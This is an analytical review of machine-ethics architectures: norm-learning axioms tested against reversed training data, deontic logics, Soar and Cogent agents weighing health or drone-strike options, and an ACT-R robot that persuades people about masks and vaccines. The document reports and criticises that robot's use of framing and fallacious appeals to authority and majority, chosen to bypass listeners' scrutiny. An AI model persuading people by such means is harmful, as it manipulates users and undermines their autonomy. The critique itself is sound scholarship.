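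if *x* implies *y*, and *y* is impermissible, then *x* is impermissible.

To apply this rule to shoving, the system sets up a hypothetical event in which someone shoves a patient and tries to prove that someone in it is harming an agent. If the knowledge base contains the fact that shoving people harms them, the proof succeeds, and the robot will not adopt the night staff's norm, however many teachers recommend shoving. The robot keeps its belief about what the staff think, which could help it predict their behaviour.

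This protection depends on the facts in the robot's knowledge base. If the three instead told the robot to lock wandering patients in, and none of those facts connected a locked door with harm or freedom, the proof would fail. The robot would then adopt the norm as a local convention, like a rule about which trolley the clean sheets go on.

The axiom about helping protects much less, because obligations spread in the opposite direction:

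if *x* implies *y*, and *x* is obligatory, then *y* is obligatory.

Someone who must help must also do whatever helping always involves, but they need not help in any particular way, since another way might satisfy the duty. The robot therefore cannot derive a duty to help a patient who has fallen from a general duty to help. If most of the staff told it not to help her, it would probably adopt that norm.

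### The Inverted World

Olson and Forbus tested the axioms on 109 transgressions from psychological studies of moral development, 34 of them moral (such as hitting people) and 75 conventional (such as eating with one's fingers). They created an "Inverted World" by reversing every evaluation, so that the training data labeled hitting people as obligatory. They trained the system on these data with and without the axioms, then had it evaluate each act.

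| Norms tested | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral, based on an obligation | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventional | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

For conventional norms, "correct" means that the system adopted the reversed convention. It failed to do so once, because it found a connection in the knowledge base between talking back to a teacher and harm. The system identified the expected axiom for 26 of the 28 moral norms it got right. When trained on the original data, both versions evaluated every act correctly, but their justifications did not improve.

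The zeros were inevitable, because a system that learns only from testimony will repeat reversed testimony. The perfect score on prohibitions is more informative, but the researchers had first added concepts that the axioms needed and the knowledge base lacked. Olson (2025) reports the same scores with seven axioms in the dissertation *A Formal Theory of Norms*, and mentions 120 added facts and 20 added rules. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted the axioms. The experiment shows that the axioms can block bad teaching when the system has the relevant facts, but it gives little indication of how often the system would have them on a real ward.

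The failures on obligations have a clearer cause, the direction in which obligations spread. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the duty to help with more specific duties, or having the system reason about omissions, so that refusing to share might count as hindering someone's freedom. They had not tried either.

### When a speaker changes the rules

Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order people speak in. This suits a survey of a community, but one person's instructions need different treatment because people add exceptions and change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, present a logic in which later statements can cancel conclusions from earlier ones. Where the contexts overlap, it works as follows:

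- If a speaker says that *a* is obligatory, everything that *a* implies is obligatory too. The speaker cancels this by later denying that *a*, or something more general than *a*, is obligatory.
- If a speaker says that *a* is impermissible, every more specific act *b* is impermissible too. The speaker cancels this for *b* by later allowing *b* itself, a more specific act, or an act between *b* and *a*.

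If someone says "do not cook vegetables" and later "you must help cook vegetables", the later statement creates an exception for helping, and the rest of the ban stands. If the statements come in the reverse order, the ban cancels the duty to help completely.

Designers of multi-agent systems often resolve conflicts between norms with separate rules of thumb, such as preferring the more recent norm or the more specific one. Olson and colleagues prove that the preference for recent norms follows from their logic, but they call the preference for specific norms a red herring. If someone says "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning", the more specific ban holds whichever is said first, because the two norms don't conflict. One can obey both by cooking something else.

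These proofs assume that norms spread to more general or more specific acts in this way, and they cover only a single speaker's statements. They also don't show that the latest statement is the best one to follow. If a ward manager told the hospital robot to sound its alarm when a patient is on the floor, and later to keep it silent at night, the logic would make the robot stay silent beside a patient who fell at night. The order of the manager's two instructions is poor evidence of which matters more. The demand scale that Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose would be a better guide, if the robot had learned the right values.

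Olson and Salas-Damian tested a simplified version in SocialBot, a Companion that chats with members of a computer science department and tells them about one another's tastes. Before revealing a preference, SocialBot must prove that the preference's owner considers doing so permissible. If it can't, it declines to answer. It therefore treats anything the owner has not mentioned as forbidden, which avoids the danger of relying on an incomplete list of prohibitions. For harmless acts, such as sitting on a couch, Olson recommends the opposite default, under which an act is permitted unless it is forbidden.

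SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict. In one, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot replies that it can't say. The permission doesn't specify a listener, so it is broader than the ban in that respect and does not create an exception to it. The test results are good evidence that the program implements the logic, though only for one kind of act and in restricted English.

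SocialBot also treats an obligation as only a permission. If a hospital robot built the same way were told that it must call a nurse when a patient falls, it would be allowed to call one but would not acquire the goal of doing so. It would therefore not meet the requirement that prescriptions create goals.

### Learning social norms in conversation

SONAR (SOcial Norm Aware Robots; Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) is a control architecture that lets a robot recognise everyday social norms, act on them and learn them over time while it interacts with people. It combines large language models, fuzzy logic (in which a statement can be true to a degree) and reasoning from beliefs, desires and intentions.

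A Nao robot running SONAR held casual conversations with individual participants. People found these interactions more positive and enjoyable than those with a robot that had no explicit awareness of social norms, and they trusted the SONAR robot more. In separate simulations, SONAR learned adequate behaviour for different societies from a relatively small amount of data.

These are better tests of social fit than anything in the Companion work, because real people took part and judged the result. But they would not show whether a robot had learned something wrong. If a robot joined the night staff in mocking a confused patient, the staff might rate it highly for both enjoyment and trust. Adapting quickly to a new society is an advantage only if the society's norms are acceptable, and in the Inverted World it would be a fault.

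### Who chooses the axioms

In the dissertation, Olson develops his earlier argument that an agent without axioms gets its morals right only by luck. He compares such an agent to Gullible Joe, whose friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if it were, Joe would not know it, because he would have believed his friends either way. Joe could check by examining the moon, but the agent cannot check its norms this way because no sensor detects wrongness. Olson concludes that only more basic norms can correct a norm, and that this chain has to end in axioms. The argument assumes that objective moral truths exist.

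One objection is that designers are teachers too, and Olson grants in the dissertation that this appears to be true. He replies that designers should choose the axioms behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device of imagining that one does not know one's own place in society, but he admits that he is not sure this answers the objection. His own test counts against him, because different designers might have given the agent different axioms that it held just as firmly.

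Axioms move the disagreement to an earlier stage, but this has advantages. People can read and dispute seven short axioms more easily than thousands of training examples, they can do so before the robot works with a patient, and a crowd of malicious users cannot change the outcome.

However, much of the disagreement is about what the axioms apply to. Olson and Forbus's system can prove that kicking a dog is wrong only because its knowledge base classes dogs as agents. People who argue about the treatment of animals might all accept the axiom against harm but disagree about that entry. Olson and Forbus also want their theory to reject the belief, reported among Brahmans, that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Someone who holds this belief can also accept the axiom against harm. The system rejects the conclusion because of what its designers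 think about souls, and that decision is one entry among nearly a million, where few people would look for it.

The axioms also prevent good teachers from correcting the agent. Olson and Forbus tested good axioms with bad teachers, but not bad axioms or mistaken facts with good teachers. If the knowledge base classed an injection only as harm, the robot would keep treating injections as impermissible even if every nurse told it otherwise. Olson and Forbus discuss a similar case, in which a surgeon has to cut a patient to cure her. They welcome the resulting contradiction because it reveals a dilemma, which the system might resolve by comparing degrees of harm.

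Olson also considers a weaker role for the axioms, in which the system would report a reason against an action and a human would decide. A nurse could then overrule the robot about the injection, but the night staff could also overrule it about the shoving.

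## Soar and Cogent: agents that apply a named ethical theory

An agent with Olson's few fixed axioms still learns most of its norms from other people. A designer can also give an agent a general ethical theory and have it judge each case by that theory. Two of the nine implementations that Hajdas reviews do this. One is a home service robot built on Soar, one of the oldest cognitive architectures. The other is a pair of agents, written in a modelling language called Cogent, that face a decision about a drone strike.

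### How Soar chooses an action

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes an agent's know-how as if–then rules stored in procedural memory. In Soar's version of the usual decision cycle, these rules propose operators, Soar's term for actions and steps in reasoning, and add preferences among them. A fixed procedure then chooses an operator.

Suppose that Ada, who has diabetes, asks a home robot for ice cream.

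1. Input. The request enters working memory, along with whatever the robot has on file about Ada's health.
2. Proposal. All rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. They might propose three operators: serve the ice cream, offer fruit instead, or refuse.
3. Preferences. Further rules compare the candidates. A rule can call an operator acceptable, reject it, rank it above or below another, mark it as best or worst, or declare several operators indifferent.
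4. Selection. The procedure removes rejected operators and applies the rankings to the others. If one is left, Soar selects it. If the rules have declared the remaining ones indifferent, Soar picks one of them.
5. Application and output. Rules for the selected operator change working memory and send commands to the motors.

Soar reaches an impasse when the preferences do not select an operator, because two operators tie, each ranks above the other, or no rule proposes one. It then creates a substate, a temporary workspace in which the agent uses the same cycle to decide what to do next. There the agent might simulate serving the ice cream and offering the fruit, and compare the results. The outcome returns to the original state as a new preference. Soar can also store it as a rule, so that the agent does not have to deliberate the next time.

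This gives designers two ways to write a norm. They can use a reject preference as a hard constraint, since Soar will not select a rejected operator however well it ranks otherwise, or a ranking based on scores as a soft constraint. When norms conflict, an impasse lets a Soar agent reason about the conflict in a substate, whereas DIARC's planner stops if no plan satisfies every norm. But a Soar agent without any knowledge of how to weigh the norms will reach another impasse in the substate.

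### A robot that refuses to walk

In *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) connected Soar to the Robot Operating System, software that passes messages between a robot's programs. Separate programs handled speech and image recognition and sent Soar an identification number for each command or symbol they recognised. The robot, a small humanoid, could recognise six spoken commands, including "Stand", "Down" and "Go".

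At first it obeyed all six commands. Then someone showed it an X, which stood for danger, and it refused to walk forward, saying "Sorry, I cannot do it". It kept refusing that command until someone showed it an O, which meant the danger had passed. According to Dang and colleagues, it also responded correctly when people mixed the commands and symbols in arbitrary order.

Dang and colleagues describe the X as a sign of an "abnormal or immoral situation", but the person holding it up has already made that judgment, and the robot would refuse in the same way whatever the X meant. The task also needs few of Soar's capabilities. Each of the four pairs of rules for the camera connects a symbol, or a symbol and a command, to one response, so there is hardly anything to compare. They criticise DIARC for its limited semantic, episodic and procedural memory and learning, which they consider essential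 to ethical reasoning, but their own demonstration relies on a handful of hand-written rules.

### Obeying, partly obeying and refusing

The same group's *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (2017) goes further by having the robot compare its options. In the simulation, family members ask for food, and the program receives health data about the user in each run. According to Hajdas, the agent ranks the available actions by a utility score and takes the highest. It can obey the request, disobey it, or obey in part, for instance by suggesting a different food.

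One scoring rule can produce all three responses, as an example with invented numbers shows. An option's score is the pleasure it gives plus its effect on health, and pleasure is 5 for ice cream, 2 for fruit and −2 for a refusal.

| Who is asking | Ice cream | Fruit | Refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no health problems | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 | −2 + 0 = −2 | Obey |
| Ada, who has diabetes | 5 − 8 = −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 + 0 = −2 | Obey in part |
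| A diabetic who is allergic to the only fruit in the house | 5 − 8 = −3 | 2 − 9 = −7 | −2 + 0 = −2 | Refuse |

In Soar, one rule could compute the scores and another could turn every difference in score into a "better than" preference. Choosing a scale that makes pleasure and health comparable is harder. If the designers multiply pleasure by 3, ice cream scores 15 − 8 = 7 for Ada and fruit scores 6 − 1 = 5, so she gets the ice cream. With a multiplier below about 2.3, she would get the fruit, and utilitarianism alone does not determine which side of that threshold the designers should choose.

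Hajdas reports that a run counted as successful if the agent ranked its actions and selected the one with the highest score, so a correct program passes whatever the scores are. If a typing error gave ice cream a health effect of +8 for diabetics, the robot would serve it to Ada and still pass. The test is a reasonable check on the software, but it does not examine the scores, which are the only basis for calling the robot's conduct good.

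### Are Asimov's laws utilitarian?

Hajdas describes the robot's ethics as utilitarianism inspired by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, roughly, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The laws are an odd basis for utilitarianism because they form a strict order, so no amount of obedience makes up for any harm to a person.

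A robot that ranked harm strictly first would agree with the robot that adds up the scores only in the third row of the table above. It would not serve ice cream even to the healthy person, since fruit does less harm (0 against −1), and it would refuse Ada the fruit, since refusal does no harm. A designer could say that such small effects are not "harm" in Asimov's sense, but then someone would have to set a threshold for what counts as harm.

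It does not help that both robots can maximise a score. A programmer can reproduce the strict order by giving harm such a large weight that obedience never outweighs it, and a score can represent any consistent ranking of a finite list of options. So "selects the action with the highest utility" is not enough to make an agent utilitarian. Two further things matter:

- What the score measures. For a utilitarian, it has to be happiness or well-being. Obedience and the robot's own survival count only as means to it. If a child ordered the robot to pour the milk down the sink, and this would please nobody, a utilitarian robot would have no reason to comply. Asimov's second law would require it to, as long as nobody came to harm.
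- Whose happiness it includes. A utilitarian has to count everyone the action affects, including a brother who wanted the last of the ice cream. A score based on the health of the person asking leaves him out.

The partial obedience of Dang and colleagues' robot suggests that it makes trade-offs, which brings it closer to utilitarianism than to Asimov's laws. But "a welfare score for the user" probably describes it better than either name. They propose to add deontological reasoning later, and a reject preference would be a natural place to start.

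### Choosing the most coherent set of propositions

Sivaraj and Yilmaz (2019) present Cogent as a language for specifying an agent's decision-making as a network, based on the theory of cognitive coherence. The nodes can be any kind of proposition, including facts, principles and possible actions. Links show which nodes fit together and which conflict, and the agent looks for the combination that fits together best instead of scoring actions one by one.

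The philosopher Paul Thagard formalized this idea by dividing the propositions into a set *A* that the agent accepts and a set *R* that it rejects. Every link has a weight.

- A division satisfies a positive link if it puts both propositions in the same set.
- It satisfies a negative link if it puts them in different sets.

The coherence *W*(*A*, *R*) is the sum of the weights of the links that the division satisfies. The best division has the largest *W*.

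This example uses a network of four nodes (the network and its weights are not from Cogent). A drone could strike a group preparing an attack, and civilians are nearby.

- F: the facts as reported, which the agent always accepts
- G: save the greater number
- N: do not kill civilians
- S: strike

The facts support both principles, so F–G is a positive link with weight 3 and F–N a positive link with weight 1. Saving the greater number favours the strike, so G–S is positive with weight 4. The norm against killing civilians counts against it, so N–S is negative with weight 4. Since F is fixed, there are eight divisions. The last column of the table shows the results when the weights of F–G and F–N are swapped.

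| Accepted along with F | *W* if F–G = 3, F–N = 1 | *W* if F–G = 1, F–N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| G, N, S | 8 | 8 |
| G, N | 8 | 8 |
| G, S | **11** | 9 |
| N, S | 1 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 1 |
| N | 9 | **11** |
| S | 4 | 4 |
| none | 4 | 4 |

The agent strikes with the original weights and holds fire with the exchanged weights. The four links form a loop with a single conflict, so no division can satisfy all of them. The best division leaves the weakest link unsatisfied, which is why the maximum is 11 out of a possible 12 in both columns.

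When the agent strikes, it also rejects the principle that it should not kill civilians. Most people who think such a strike is justified would still accept the principle and regret breaking it. The network can represent this too. If F–G is 6, F–N is 5, G–S is 4 and N–S is 3, N–S is the weakest link, and the agent strikes while accepting both principles.

Cogent does not have to list every division. It uses a connectionist method, in which each proposition has an activation and passes some of it along its links, over and over, until the numbers settle. In a common version of the method, activations lie between −1 and 1, and the update rule is

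*a*′ = 0.95*a* + *n*(1 − *a*) if *n* > 0, and *a*′ = 0.95*a* + *n*(*a* + 1) otherwise,

where *n* is the sum of the neighbours' activations multiplied by the link weights (negative for conflicts). In the first network, take a tenth of each weight, fix F at 1 and start the other nodes at 0. The norm against killing civilians climbs to about 0.24 in four updates. By then the strike has gained enough activation to push it down again, and it falls below zero on the seventh. The agent accepts the propositions that end up positive, here G and S, which is also the best division in the table.

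An earlier paper, *Computational models of ethical decision-making* (2017), uses coherence to assess several ethical principles at once and manage conflicts between them in context. Its subtitle calls this a model of reflective equilibrium, the method that Awad and colleagues also adapt. The resemblance is only partial, because a person seeking reflective equilibrium may rewrite a principle, for instance by adding an exception for imminent attacks, while a network of this kind can only accept or reject the principles that a programmer has put into it.

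### Two agents and a drone strike

Levent Yilmaz and Sunit Sivaraj apply Cogent to a lethal strike in *A Cognitive Architecture for Verifiable System Ethics via Explainable Autonomy* (2019). According to Hajdas, the strike by an uncrewed aircraft has a high expected payoff but may kill civilians. The agents take a utilitarian approach in one experiment and a deontological approach in another. The utilitarian agent must weigh civilian deaths against the lives the strike would save, while the deontological agent must check whether the strike would breach a duty. For Hajdas, the main result is that developers can build both agents in the same language and then observe their reasoning. He does not report how either agent's decisions changed with the number of people at risk.

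A coherence network turns duties into soft constraints unless its designers are careful. The agent in the last column of the table looks deontological, but if the weight of F–G grows with the number of lives the strike would save, the agent strikes once that weight reaches 4, because F–N, at 3, is then the weakest link. To prevent this, the designers can raise both F–N and N–S above 4. G–S, at 4, is then weaker than either of them, so the agent holds fire however large F–G becomes. In a larger network, the designers can ensure this by giving each link of the prohibition more weight than all the links outside the prohibition combined. An agent without such weights has a threshold beyond which it breaks the prohibition. Some deontologists accept such thresholds, but the agent's designers ought to know where its threshold is.

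Yilmaz and Sivaraj's paper has "verifiable" in its title, but its form of verification is more modest than the usual one in computer science. Verifying a program usually means proving that it has some property for every possible input. The argument about the weakest link is a small proof of this kind, showing that the agent never strikes when civilians are nearby. For the paper's own form of verification, Hajdas describes visualisation tools that let engineers watch the network during a simulation and check its reasoning, which he classes as a qualitative method of debugging. Engineers can use these tools to see that the agent struck because the norm about civilians had lost its activation, but not to prove that the same thing will never happen with other inputs.

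Yilmaz and Sivaraj acknowledge that testing of autonomous systems is still at an early stage. Cogent also lacks type checking, which automatically detects expressions that combine incompatible kinds of elements. A programmer who linked a principle to the wrong node might therefore discover the mistake only when the agent made a strange decision.

### Choosing the theory

Neither system chose its own theory. Dang and colleagues made the home robot utilitarian, and Hajdas found no detailed reasons for the choice. Cogent's users decide which principles go into a network and how much weight each one gets. In the illustration above, the choice between striking and holding fire depended entirely on that decision.

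*Embedded ethics* shows the dependence by applying formal models of utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and the doctrine of double effect to ethical dilemmas. The doctrine allows an act with a bad side effect under certain conditions, including that the harm is not the means to the good result and is not out of proportion to it. It might permit the drone strike if the civilians' deaths contributed nothing to stopping the attack, and forbid it if the plan was to kill them to frighten the attackers, whereas a simple count of lives would treat the two strikes alike.

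Yilmaz and Sivaraj suggest that future agents could reason at a higher level and choose between competing ethical models. Such an agent would still need a standard for choosing, which somebody would have to supply. The 2017 paper avoids committing to a single theory by assessing many principles at once, but this still requires weights. A language model could perhaps supply some of the links. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman uses language models to evaluate whether propositions are consistent with each other. That could reveal that "strike" conflicts with "do not kill civilians", but not how much the conflict should matter.

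As with Olson's axioms, people can dispute an openly stated theory before the robot meets a patient. This is only a weak reason to build the agent from a theory, because naming a theory doesn't set the important numbers, as the ice cream example showed. In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Lund University, Stenseke (2025) argues that designers should instead develop moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work.

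### The cost of an exact answer

Even if everyone agreed on the theory and the weights, the agent might be unable to compute what the theory requires. Stenseke analyses how computational resources enable and constrain ethical decision-making, and the constraint is easy to state exactly for coherence.

With 50 undecided propositions there are 2⁵⁰ possible divisions. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 13 days. With 100 propositions it would need about 40 trillion years. A better algorithm could skip most of the divisions, but it can't be expected to be fast on every network. When all the links in a network are negative, the best division puts as much weight as possible on links between the two sets. Finding it is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the network's size would yield similarly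 fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

The result assumes that the agent must find the best division, not merely a good one, for any network a programmer might write. The conclusion that no fast algorithm exists also assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. Some networks are easy to divide, such as those whose links form no loops. The agent can satisfy every link in such a network by starting at one node and working outwards.

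Utilitarian calculation is also easy in small cases and can be hard in larger ones. The home robot compares three responses to one request, which takes almost no computation. If it planned 30 meals with three options each, there would be 3³⁰ possible menus, about 200 trillion. If each meal affected health independently, the robot could choose meals one at a time and would need only 90 scores. But the effect of today's dessert on a diabetic may depend on what else she eats, and more complex interactions between meals can rule out this shortcut. Using rules instead doesn't guarantee an easier problem. DIARC's planner only has to satisfy its norms, but it does so by solving a Boolean formula, and that problem is also NP-hard in general.

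In practice, agents use approximations. CareBot's designers proposed to cap the number of people in a simulation, and Cogent's spreading activation may stop at a division that is good but not the best. For coherence, a fast algorithm guarantees an average result of at least 87.8% of the maximum. That guarantee applies only to the total weight, so the decision may differ from that of the best division. If F–N in the first drone network were 2 instead of 1, the best division would still score 11 and include the strike. The best division without the strike would score 10, or 91% of the maximum, and an agent with that guarantee could return either one.

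## A persuasive storytelling robot built on ACT-R

Virtue ethics is harder to program than utilitarianism or deontology, and only one of the implementations that Hajdas reviews starts from it. In *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R*, Augello, Città and colleagues (2021) built a robot that talks with people about COVID-19 rules and vaccination and tries to persuade those who are unwilling to comply. They gave it a setting for open-mindedness, which they treat as a virtue of people who argue, and arguments that they expect to work without the listener thinking much. Among the agents in Hajdas's review that are meant to act well, it is the only one with a user study.

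### Facts, rules and activation

ACT-R, which began as a theory of human cognition, has two kinds of long-term memory. Declarative memory stores facts as chunks. Each chunk has a type and a list of attributes with values. For example, a chunk of type "precaution" might have the attribute "topic" with the value "mask". Procedural memory stores if–then rules like Soar's, known as production rules.

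The architecture also has modules for particular jobs, such as hearing, speech and declarative memory. Each module has a buffer, a small store through which it exchanges information with the rest of the system. A rule can fire when the contents of the buffers match its conditions. It might then ask declarative memory for a fact about masks. If several chunks fit the request, ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest activation. The activation of chunk *i* is

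*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ + *e*,

where

- *B*ᵢ is the base-level activation, which is higher for chunks that the agent has used recently and often;
- *W*ⱼ is the amount of activation that comes from *j*, one of the chunks in the agent's current goal;
- *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the association from *j* to *i*;
- *e* is random noise.

The sum in the middle is the spreading activation. Suppose that the current goal contains the chunks "mask" and "unwilling user", each with a weight of 0.5. The fact that masks protect one's family has a base level of 0.2 and associations of 2 with "mask" and 1 with "unwilling user", so its activation is 0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.7. The fact that soap removes the virus has a base level of 0.9, because the robot has just used it, but its only association is one of 0.4 with "mask". Its activation is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The robot retrieves the fact about masks unless the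 noise favours the other one by more than 0.6. (The numbers are invented.)

Augello and colleagues chose ACT-R partly for this mechanism, because they wanted a conversation that does not follow a fixed sequence. They say spreading activation retrieves the rules that manage the dialogue. But activation in ACT-R belongs to chunks, so it presumably influences the rules indirectly, through the facts in the buffers that the rules match. They used ACT-R as a blueprint for an agent and did not test whether the agent processes information as people do.

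### Needs that drive the conversation

Augello and colleagues designed the agent, InfoRob, for a physical robot, but pandemic restrictions kept visitors out of their laboratory, so they connected ACT-R to a 3D game engine and put a simulated robot online. InfoRob chooses among sentences they wrote in advance.

During the conversation, the program records how much the user knows about each topic and how willing the user is to follow the advice. It also records the current and previous scenes (a scene is a topic or phase of the conversation) and the robot's current needs. A need is a gap between an expected value and the current one, and the robot selects dialogue acts to close it.

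| Need | When it arises | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Social affiliation | At the start | Greets the user and introduces itself |
| Competence | When it has to find out what the user knows | Asks questions, then explains or reinforces the facts |
| Assessment of intention | When it has to find out what the user plans to do | Asks whether the user will follow the rule |
| Argumentation | When the user's intention is low | Uses a persuasive argument |
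| Climax | When the story calls for a conflict | Asks the user to imagine being someone who cannot follow the rule |
| Open-mindedness | In such a conflict, if the ethical setting is on | Suggests an alternative |

The needs determine when the robot tries to persuade someone. The choice of argument is random, from three techniques:

- Framing describes the same facts in a way that favours one conclusion. Food that is 60% lean meat is also 40% fat, but the first description makes it sound healthier. People also tend to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains, so the robot can present a refusal as a loss.
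- An appeal to the majority (*argumentum ad populum*) treats a statement as true because most people believe it.
- An appeal to authority (*argumentum ad verecundiam*), as Augello and colleagues define it, treats a statement as true because of who makes it, although that person's achievements are in an unrelated field.

Every conversation is structured as a story, with an introduction, a build-up and a climax in which the user plays a role. Augello and colleagues chose a story over direct instructions because forceful advice can cause reactance, in which people reject the advice or do the opposite. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot with many social cues, including an emotional tone of voice, caused the most reactance. A robot with minimal cues caused less reactance than written advice on a screen.

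### The mask allergy, with the setting on and off

The ethical part of the design comes from virtue argumentation theory, which studies the arguer's character as well as the argument. Some of an arguer's virtues are skills, and others are attitudes, such as respect for other points of view and a willingness to expose one's own beliefs to criticism. Augello and colleagues focus on open-mindedness and adopt a definition in which an open-minded arguer listens carefully, takes what others say seriously and is prepared to accept it. They trace the approach to Aristotle, who described the traits, including honesty, that make a speaker seem trustworthy and therefore convincing.

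In the program, this virtue is the last need in the table. It can arise only if the robot has the open-minded profile, which the program assigns or withholds at random at the start of each conversation. The published example shows the difference it makes:

1. The user has heard the facts about masks but still does not intend to wear one. This creates the argumentation need, and the random choice falls on framing. The robot tells the user that going without a mask raises the risk of infection by 80%, and that family and friends might catch the virus with dramatic consequences.
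2. The climax need arises. The robot admits that the rule is a problem for some people, and asks the user to imagine being allergic to the material of the mask.
3. The robot asks about the user's willingness again, now in this role.
4. With the setting on, the robot suggests that someone with this allergy can reduce the risk by keeping a distance and washing their hands often. This happens even if the user still refuses to wear a mask. With the setting off, the robot does not consider an alternative.

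Hajdas summarises the example as a robot that stops insisting on masks when a user reports an allergy, but in the dialogue the user reports nothing, and the allergy is part of the robot's story. The scene is also meant to persuade, by emphasising that everyone else should follow the rules to protect vulnerable people.

The setting would matter to a user who really had the allergy. With it off, the robot would frighten her about infecting her family, mention her allergy and then give her no advice. With it on, she would at least learn that she is not expected to do the impossible. But the advice would add little, since keeping a distance and washing hands were already rules for everybody. Someone attending to her problem would probably first suggest a mask made of a different material.

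### What 63 people reported

Augello and colleagues recruited 23 men and 40 women, all native Italian speakers, mainly from open Facebook groups but also through WhatsApp. In the Facebook groups, they contacted people who had criticised the vaccines. They told participants the trial was about the level of information the robot provided. Participants talked to the simulated robot and then filled in a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 10.

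| Question | Who answered | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good was the interaction? | Everyone | 8.79 | 1.66 |
| Would such a system help to raise awareness? | Everyone | 7.65 | 2.20 |
| Would a real robot help more? | Everyone | 6.57 | 2.73 |
| Did imagining the allergy help you to re-evaluate your views? | People who met the open-minded robot | Above 7.5 | Not reported |

One of the study's two comparisons concerned the persuasive arguments, which the robot used only on people unwilling to follow its advice. Just four participants disagreed with wearing masks and seven with getting vaccinated. Even if these were eleven different people and each heard one argument, there were fewer than four people per technique on average.

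The questionnaire repeated the robot's arguments as statements and asked how far people agreed. Sceptics who had heard the framing argument or the appeal to authority agreed with it more than sceptics who had not, but those who had heard the appeal to the majority agreed with it less. Augello and colleagues report no p-values and name no statistical test for these differences. They say the numbers are too low for definitive conclusions, but take the first two results as a sign of a persuasive effect. With two or three people in a group, one unusually agreeable person could produce such a difference. The sceptics also did not rate the statements before the conversation, so nobody knows whether they changed their minds.

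They consider dropping the appeal to the majority from future versions, since an earlier study of news recommendations had also found it ineffective. That is a reasonable guess, but this experiment adds little evidence for it. The questionnaire statement combines two claims, that masks hinder the spread of the virus and that the vast majority of people say so, and a sceptic could have rejected either one.

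The sceptics rated the effectiveness of the whole dialogue at about 5 to 5.5, with no significant difference between the three techniques. Augello and colleagues call this result "quite impressive" for such a critical audience. The ratings are close to the middle of the scale, and the study had no comparison group of sceptics who talked to a robot without persuasive arguments.

The other comparison is better, because every participant heard the allergy story and the program assigned the open-minded profile at random. People who met the open-minded robot gave an average rating above 7.5 when asked whether the story had helped them re-evaluate their views. Augello and colleagues show the other group's ratings only in a chart, and again report no statistical test. If the two groups were about the same size, and the answers varied as much as those to the question about raising awareness, chance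 could easily produce a difference of about one point.

They conclude that the story makes the dialogue more persuasive, but only when the robot is open-minded. The data do not support the claim about the story, because no participant had a dialogue without one. It is also unclear what people meant by re-evaluating their views. At least 59 of the 63 participants did not object to masks. If imagining an allergy changed their opinions at all, it may have made them more tolerant of people without masks. That would be a good result for open-mindedness, but it would not serve the aim of increasing mask-wearing.

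Augello and colleagues asked people whether the robot had seemed willing to take their needs into account. The answers could have shown whether people noticed its open-mindedness, but they are not clearly reported. The setting may have worked simply because the open-minded robot gave one more piece of practical advice. The study also did not compare ACT-R with an ordinary scripted chatbot, and Hajdas notes that it reached no definite conclusion about how suitable the architecture is.

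### Arguments chosen to avoid scrutiny

Augello and colleagues base the robot's arguments on a theory of persuasion with two routes. On the central route, people consider an argument deliberately and logically. On the peripheral route, they pay little attention and react quickly to surface features. The researchers' working hypothesis is that InfoRob should persuade through the peripheral route. They chose the three techniques because they assume that people process them automatically, which evades some forms of deliberate control.

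This seems hard to combine with open-mindedness. An arguer who takes other people's thinking seriously would normally want them to think about the argument and point out what is wrong with it.

The ethical setting does not help, because it does not influence the arguments. It only adds a suggestion for a role that the robot itself has introduced. In the example, the user hears the claim about the 80% before the setting makes any difference, and the open-minded robot draws from the same three techniques as the other one. The program also does not record the user's reasons. Someone who refuses a vaccine after a bad reaction to an earlier dose and someone who refuses because of a rumour can have the same levels of knowledge and willingness, and the robot would then treat them alike. Nothing the user says can change the robot's conclusion about masks or vaccines.

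Augello and colleagues reply that such arguments should not be considered irrational even when invalid, because they can be useful heuristics. This is true of many arguments from authority. Most people cannot evaluate a vaccine trial, and those who trust what nearly all doctors recommend will usually be right. The popularity of a belief can also be some evidence that it is true, at least if the people who hold it had a chance to check it for themselves.

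However, the reply does not cover the appeal to authority as they define it. Their definition describes trusting a famous footballer about masks, which is not a sensible shortcut in the way that trusting an epidemiologist is. The reply also addresses whether the listener is rational, but the ethical problem is the speaker's conduct. It may be reasonable for a tired person to accept a plausible claim without checking it, but that does not make it respectful for the speaker to wait until she is tired.

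One possible test is whether an argument would still work if the robot disclosed why it was using it. "Nearly all doctors recommend this, and you can't easily check the trials yourself" passes this test, while "A celebrity recommends this, and people tend to believe celebrities" fails. The framing argument about masks is somewhere in between. Danger to one's family is a relevant reason that a listener can think about, but the robot cites a rise of 80% without giving the starting point, so the rise could be from 1% to 1.8% or from 30% to 54%.

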